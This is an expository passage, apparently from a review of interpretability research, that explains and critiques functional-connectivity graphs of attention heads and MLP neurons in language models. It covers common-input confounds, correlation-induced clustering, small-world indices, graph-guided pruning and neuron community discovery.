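Researchers can also build a functional graph from a model's activity as it processes text, so that the graph depends on how the model behaves and not only on what its weights would allow. The nodes are still attention heads or neurons, but an edge means that two of them tend to be active, or to matter, at the same time. The graph can also link two heads in the same layer, even though they never exchange signals. The drawback is that an edge no longer implies that anything passes between its nodes.

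The method comes from brain imaging. A scanner measures blood oxygen, a proxy for neural activity, throughout the brain every second or so, often while the person rests. Researchers then correlate the readings from each pair of regions. They call the result functional connectivity, to distinguish it from the physical wiring, or structural connectivity. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2016) points out in a set of slides that anatomy constrains functional connectivity but that the two don't mirror each other. If region A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C will often appear connected too.

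In a transformer, activity is measured at each token rather than at each time point in a brain scan. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of varied text and recorded the length of the vector that each attention head added to the residual stream at each token. The edge between two heads is the correlation between their series of lengths.

### Heads that share an input

The main problem with such a graph is common input, a signal that reaches two nodes and makes their activity correlate without either influencing the other. All heads in a layer read the same stream before any of them writes to it. When the model processes existing text, they therefore can't affect one another, and any real correlation between them must come from what they both read. According to Li and colleagues, this inflates correlations within layers "by orders of magnitude".

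Suppose the activity of two heads, x and y, has two parts that vary equally. One part follows the length of the stream, z, and the other is the head's own. The heads then have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with z. The standard correction is the partial correlation, which removes whatever z can predict:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

The numerator is 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so the edge disappears. Li and colleagues apply this correction to every pair of heads, using the length of the stream at each token as z. They compare it to a common step in brain imaging that removes the average signal of the whole brain.

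But heads share much more than the stream's length, which is a single number. Suppose the stream alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two heads are active only when it is (1, 0). The stream's length is always 1, so correcting for it changes nothing, and the heads still have a correlation of 1. Li and colleagues' formula also uses the stream at layer 0, which in the usual numbering is before any head has written to it. The correction therefore misses everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, which heads in a late layer share. Their corrected graphs still show strong correlations within layers in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B.

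Two heads that respond to the same feature of the text may well have similar roles, and a functional graph can reveal this where a graph of connections can't. But it would be a mistake to treat a group of such heads as a circuit whose parts communicate.

### Why correlation produces triangles

Functional graphs have another built-in property, which affects clustering and small-worldness. If A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C can't be unrelated, because

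r_AC ≥ r_AB r_BC − √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)]

If one node's activity has a correlation of 0.8 with that of each of two others, the correlation between those two is at least 0.28. If both correlations are 0.9, the third is at least 0.62. Strong correlations therefore tend to form triangles, whereas two strong synapses in a fly's brain don't constrain a third in this way.

The effect can be large even in random data. Suppose each head's activity is a mixture of two unrelated signals, cos θ times the first plus sin θ times the second, with a random angle θ for each head. The correlation between two heads is then the cosine of the difference between their angles. Keeping the strongest 25% of correlations links every pair of heads whose angles differ by less than 45 degrees. Two neighbours of the same head have a 75% chance of being within 45 degrees of each other, so the clustering coefficient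 is 0.75. Randomly rewiring the graph would reduce it to about 0.25, even though the heads had no organisation to begin with. The effect is weaker with more independent signals.

Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore demonstrated this bias for brain networks in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (2012). They found that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random ones, and so more likely to count as small-world, while partial correlation networks are inherently less clustered. They recommended null models that keep the structure correlation itself creates.

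The choice of null network can change a study's conclusion. In *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, Hosseini and Kesler (2013) correlated the volumes of 90 brain regions across 31 healthy children and adolescents, and separately across 28 survivors of leukaemia. Clustering was significantly higher in the healthy group when measured against rewired graphs (p = 0.046), but not when measured against two kinds of null network built from correlations (p = 0.15 and 0.37). Both groups still came out as small-world against the correlation-based networks, but by a smaller margin. Neither alternative is perfect, since one doesn't preserve the nodes' degrees and the other doesn't preserve the distribution of correlations.

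### Recovering known groups of heads

Li and colleagues tested whether communities in their functional graphs match known groups. They set negative correlations to zero and applied the Louvain method to find the communities.

Li and colleagues' clearest test uses Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The model uses grouped-query attention, so each layer's heads form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share their keys and values but have separate queries and output weights. Before collecting any data from the model, Li and colleagues predicted that communities would tend to keep these groups together. They measured this with purity, the share of a group's heads that belong to its most common community. Purity averaged 0.795, compared with 0.685 when they shuffled heads within each layer.

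About 3.2 of the four heads in a group shared a community, compared with 2.7 after shuffling. The shuffled value is high because a few communities contain most of a layer's heads. Splitting every layer evenly between two communities would give about the same value. So the layers and the sizes of the communities account for most of the purity, and the groups account for the rest. Layer membership can't explain that remainder, because the shuffle keeps each head in its layer. Among heads in the same layer, the average strength of correlation was also higher within groups (0.36) than between them (0.18).

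However, engineers chose these groups before training, and heads that share keys and values could have correlated outputs even with random weights. Li and colleagues present the test as recovering the architecture. The test shows that the method can detect groups, but it doesn't show that the model learned them.

The other test concerns learned structure. Earlier research had identified a circuit in GPT-2 small that the model uses to choose the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit has 26 heads with seven roles. Li and colleagues ran Louvain on all 144 heads in the model and checked whether heads with the same role fell into the same community. They measured agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its role and 1 if the communities and roles match exactly.

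Agreement between the communities and the heads' roles was 0.41 with ordinary correlations and 0.37 after the correction for the stream's length. An untrained copy of GPT-2 scored 0.05. Shuffling the roles among the 26 heads gave about 0.17, because some agreement arises by chance when there are so few heads per role. Shuffling is a better baseline than the untrained copy because it keeps the trained model's communities.

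Neither baseline accounts for depth, and the roles in this circuit are strongly sorted by depth. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, the heads that detect repeated names are in layers 0 and 3, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and all 13 heads that directly promote or suppress a name in the output (including backups) are in layers 9 to 11. Any division of the heads that roughly follows the layers will therefore agree with the roles. The last two rows of the table show the scores for divisions based only on layer number.

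| Division of GPT-2's heads | Agreement with roles | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communities, ordinary correlation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Communities, corrected for the stream's length | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Trained communities, shuffled roles | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Communities in an untrained copy | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| First six layers and last six layers | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Three blocks of four layers | 0.57 | 0.88 |

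Cutting the model in half scores better than the communities on both measures. Layering could therefore explain the whole result, but the communities may instead follow something else that happens to score similarly. A fairer test would shuffle roles only among heads at similar depths, or check whether the communities separate heads with different roles in the same layer.

The untrained copy's score of only 0.05 does not rule this explanation out, even though the copy has the same layers. Its graph had a modularity of 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the trained model, so it had almost no communities that could follow the layers. Training clearly creates structure in the activity, but it is uncertain whether this structure reflects the roles of individual heads or just a tendency of heads at similar depths to respond to the same tokens.

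### Comparing activity with weights

If functional edges came mainly from direct communication, heads with strong connections in the weights should also have correlated activity. Li and colleagues checked this for all pairs of heads in different layers, leaving out same-layer pairs, which common input affects most. The correlation between functional and weight-based edges was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of edge show practically no match, so a functional graph and a map of possible channels such as Wang's can't substitute for each other.

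Parts of the models gave higher values. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third of the layers. In Pythia-160M, it was 0.40 in the first third and −0.07 in the last. Even a correlation of 0.40 means that one kind of edge accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, and some of that may be due to depth. Connection strength in the weights changes with depth in these models, partly because the measure doesn't divide by the size of the weights. If activity also correlates more between nearby layers, the two graphs will partly match whatever individual heads do. Shuffling heads within their layers before comparing the graphs would show how much of the match comes from the layers rather than from individual heads.

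Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M to training, because both models have 12 layers of 12 heads. But the two architectures encode position differently, and Pythia runs the heads and neurons of each layer in parallel. Training the same architecture twice on different text would better isolate the effect of training.

Li and colleagues borrow only methods from neuroscience, and they treat the communities in their graph as candidates for causal tests rather than established circuits. The graph also leaves out the MLPs.

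### Does a small-world index measure reasoning ability?

A second project takes more from neuroscience than its methods. Some brain studies link small-world organisation to higher intelligence, and Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, looked for the same link in language models. They gave each model abstract puzzles and recorded every head's query vector, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. Two heads count as similar if combinations of their query entries rise and fall together from puzzle to puzzle. The strongest 25% of similarities become edges. The small-world index is then

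SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

where C is the clustering coefficient and E is the global efficiency, the average of one divided by the shortest path length over all pairs of heads. The subscript marks averages for rewired graphs in which every head keeps its degree.

The index rose with performance in every comparison. Across six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.92 to 1.82, and models with a higher index always predicted the correct answers better. During the training of Pythia-6.9B, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on the easier puzzles and from 0.46 to 1.19 on the harder ones, while prediction errors fell.

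An index below 1 means that a graph is less small-world than its rewired copies. Pythia-6.9B's index was below 1 at the first six of seven checkpoints and rose above 1 at the end of training. So better performance is associated with a higher index, but not always with a small-world graph.

Comparison with rewired graphs can't separate the effects of learning from those of architecture, because rewiring ignores which layer a head belongs to. If a model has 16 layers in four blocks of four, and every head is similar to all the heads in its own block and to no others, the graph contains no information except depth. It has about 25% of the possible edges and a clustering coefficient of 1, compared with 0.25 after rewiring. Its efficiency is 0.25, compared with about 0.63. The index is the product of these two ratios, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is the same as for Qwen3-8B. The random mixtures of two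 signals described above have an even higher index, 2.5, because rewiring also destroys the triangles that correlation creates. Huang and colleagues cite Hosseini and Kesler for their rewired graphs, but Hosseini and Kesler warn that such graphs overstate small-worldness in correlation networks.

The comparison between models is especially vulnerable to this problem because the six models have between 16 and 40 layers and the better ones are generally larger. The checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B are better evidence, because the architecture stays the same while the index changes. Training must cause that change, directly or indirectly, but almost everything else about a model also changes during training, so a steady rise over seven checkpoints doesn't connect the index to reasoning in particular. The graphs also come from the model's own answers. Huang and colleagues left out the hardest puzzles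 because current open models often fail at them, which makes the activity unreliable. Early checkpoints may have had the same trouble with easier puzzles.

The similarity score also has a statistical weakness. Most of these models have query vectors with 128 entries, but each difficulty level had only 200 puzzles. With 200 data points, two sets of 128 variables always have at least 57 pairs of linear combinations that correlate perfectly, even if the data are random. Huang and colleagues first drop the directions in which a head's queries hardly vary, which reduces the problem by an amount that depends on the head.

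Huang and colleagues also used the graph to decide which weights to prune. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that mattered most for performance tended to have more of their edge weight inside their own community and to spread less of it over other communities. They therefore removed fewer weights from heads with this pattern, and fewer from layers with many such heads. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in Qwen3-8B with 70% of its weights removed. Wanda and SparseGPT are two standard methods for choosing individual weights to remove.

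| How the removals are distributed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly | 71.1 | 30.1 |
| Increasingly towards later layers | 57.3 | 28.9 |
| By layer scores from the graph | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| By head scores from the graph | 97.6 | 40.1 |
| By both scores | 52.6 | 20.1 |

Using both scores gave the lowest error for all six models. But the head scores alone, which most directly test the idea about communities, did worse than removing weights evenly. With Wanda, the layer scores alone produced most of the gain, but a rule that uses no graph and simply removes more weights from later layers did slightly better than the layer scores. With SparseGPT, neither score helped by itself, and it isn't clear why the combination worked so well. The method may be useful for pruning models, but showing that it works because of small-world organisation would require comparing it with scores from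 a graph whose heads had been shuffled within layers.

### Other nodes and edges

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) describes a functional graph whose nodes are weight matrices, such as the one that computes queries in a particular layer. The researchers pruned three models related to Llama 2 on each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, and ChatGPT listed the skills that each question needs. An edge is strong if two matrices keep many of their weights for questions that need the same skills. Because these edges measure a kind of similarity, they tend to form triangles, as correlations do. The communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but fine-tuning only the matrices in the relevant community gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning a random set of the same size, and fine-tuning every matrix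 worked best.

*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph for each of 62,480 attention heads from 151 models. The nodes are token positions, and each edge is the part of the head's attention between two positions that doesn't depend on the input. The paper compares statistics of these graphs, such as clustering and modularity, with those of seven networks in the resting human brain. In 30 image models, similarity to the brain networks did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Each graph describes attention within one head, so these graphs can't show how a model's heads are organised.

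Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured how much the output lengths of two heads jointly predict their own next values, beyond what either head contributes separately. This gives an edge for each pair of heads, but they then averaged each head's edges into a single score. The highest scores were in the middle layers. Removing high-scoring heads from Gemma3-12B-IT reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones, but random heads from the middle layers would be a fairer comparison because the high-scoring heads are concentrated there.

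### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

A method from the AI company Goodfire handles layering better. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to the same predictions. They gave the model ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. To estimate each neuron's influence on the predicted next token, they multiplied the neuron's activity by the gradient, which is the rate at which the token's log probability changes with that activity. For each prompt, they then recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer.

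An edge connects two neurons that appear together in these lists more often than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because a few neurons influence so many predictions that they often appear together anyway. Suppose two neurons are each on the list for 100,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were independent, they would coincide about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 31, so 1,100 shared prompts would be only about three standard deviations above chance. Two independent neurons that are each on the list for 1,000 prompts would coincide 0.1 times on average, so five shared prompts would be about 15 standard deviations above chance. Shilov and colleagues used this number of standard deviations as the edge weight and kept pairs with at least five shared prompts and a weight of at least 8.

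They searched for communities with the Leiden algorithm, but instead of modularity they maximised a score called the constant Potts model. In its standard form, this is

Σ_c [w_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

where w_c is the total edge weight inside community c, n_c is its number of neurons, and γ is a constant that the researchers choose. The second term charges a fixed price γ for every pair of neurons in a community. Merging two communities therefore raises the score only if the average weight between them, counting missing edges as zero, is greater than γ.

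Unlike modularity, this rule doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the graph. Maximising modularity merges neighbouring cliques in the ring of 30 cliques. Only one of the 25 possible edges joins each clique to the next, so the average weight between them is 0.04, and any γ between 0.04 and 1 keeps them separate, however long the ring is. Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

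They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero. To count as explaining a prediction, a community had to pass three tests in at least one layer:

- Removing the community's neurons changes the prediction substantially.
- Removing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes it little.
- Removing both the community and those other neurons changes it substantially, which shows that the layers matter for this prediction at all.

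A few neurons that influence more than 20% of all predictions stayed on in the last two tests. The researchers measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, counting at least 0.7 as substantial and at most 0.2 as small. If the model had been certain of a token, these values would correspond to the token's probability falling to about 50% and 82%.

The communities explained 10.3% of the prompts in this sense. For 8.7% of prompts, a single community passed the tests in at least four layers together, and for 3.3% it did so in at least twelve. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer were enough for 6.7% of prompts.

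With thousands of communities and many combinations of layers to try, some would pass by luck. Shilov and colleagues checked this in a smaller experiment by swapping neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and layers and the number of times each neuron appeared. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. This suggests that layers, community sizes and how often each neuron appears account for somewhat under a third of the coverage, and that the grouping accounts for the rest. The GPT-2 circuit test and the small-world study lacked this kind of baseline.

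One community of six neurons, one in each of six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six and four of the always-active neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median KL divergence of 0.05.

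The six neurons have partly redundant effects. On prompts where the community passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues switched off the other MLP neurons in those layers and tried every combination of the six. Removing any one of them made almost no difference. The neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the effect alone, but two of the others could replace it. Six neurons with a common effect could therefore form a community even if they never passed signals to one another.

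The design therefore needs no wiring diagram. An edge means that two neurons matter for the same predictions, which is possible for any pair, whatever layers they are in. The chance level is therefore meaningful for every pair, whereas in a component graph the configuration model expects edges that a layered network can't have. Common input no longer causes errors either, because the claim is that the neurons jointly support a prediction, not that they communicate. The interventions then test that claim without relying on the graph. One community that lowers the probability of the word "fraction" consists of two neurons in the same layer, a group that ordinary modularity could never favour in a component graph.

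The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses computations in which neurons at one position prepare information for another. It also leaves out attention heads. For example, seven neurons that help copy a name from earlier in the text may work with induction heads, but Shilov and colleagues didn't test this. Most of the communities do simple things. A language model sorted those from one setting of γ by function and classified 42% as completing common phrases, 20% as suppressing particular tokens, and only 4% as retrieving information or calculating.
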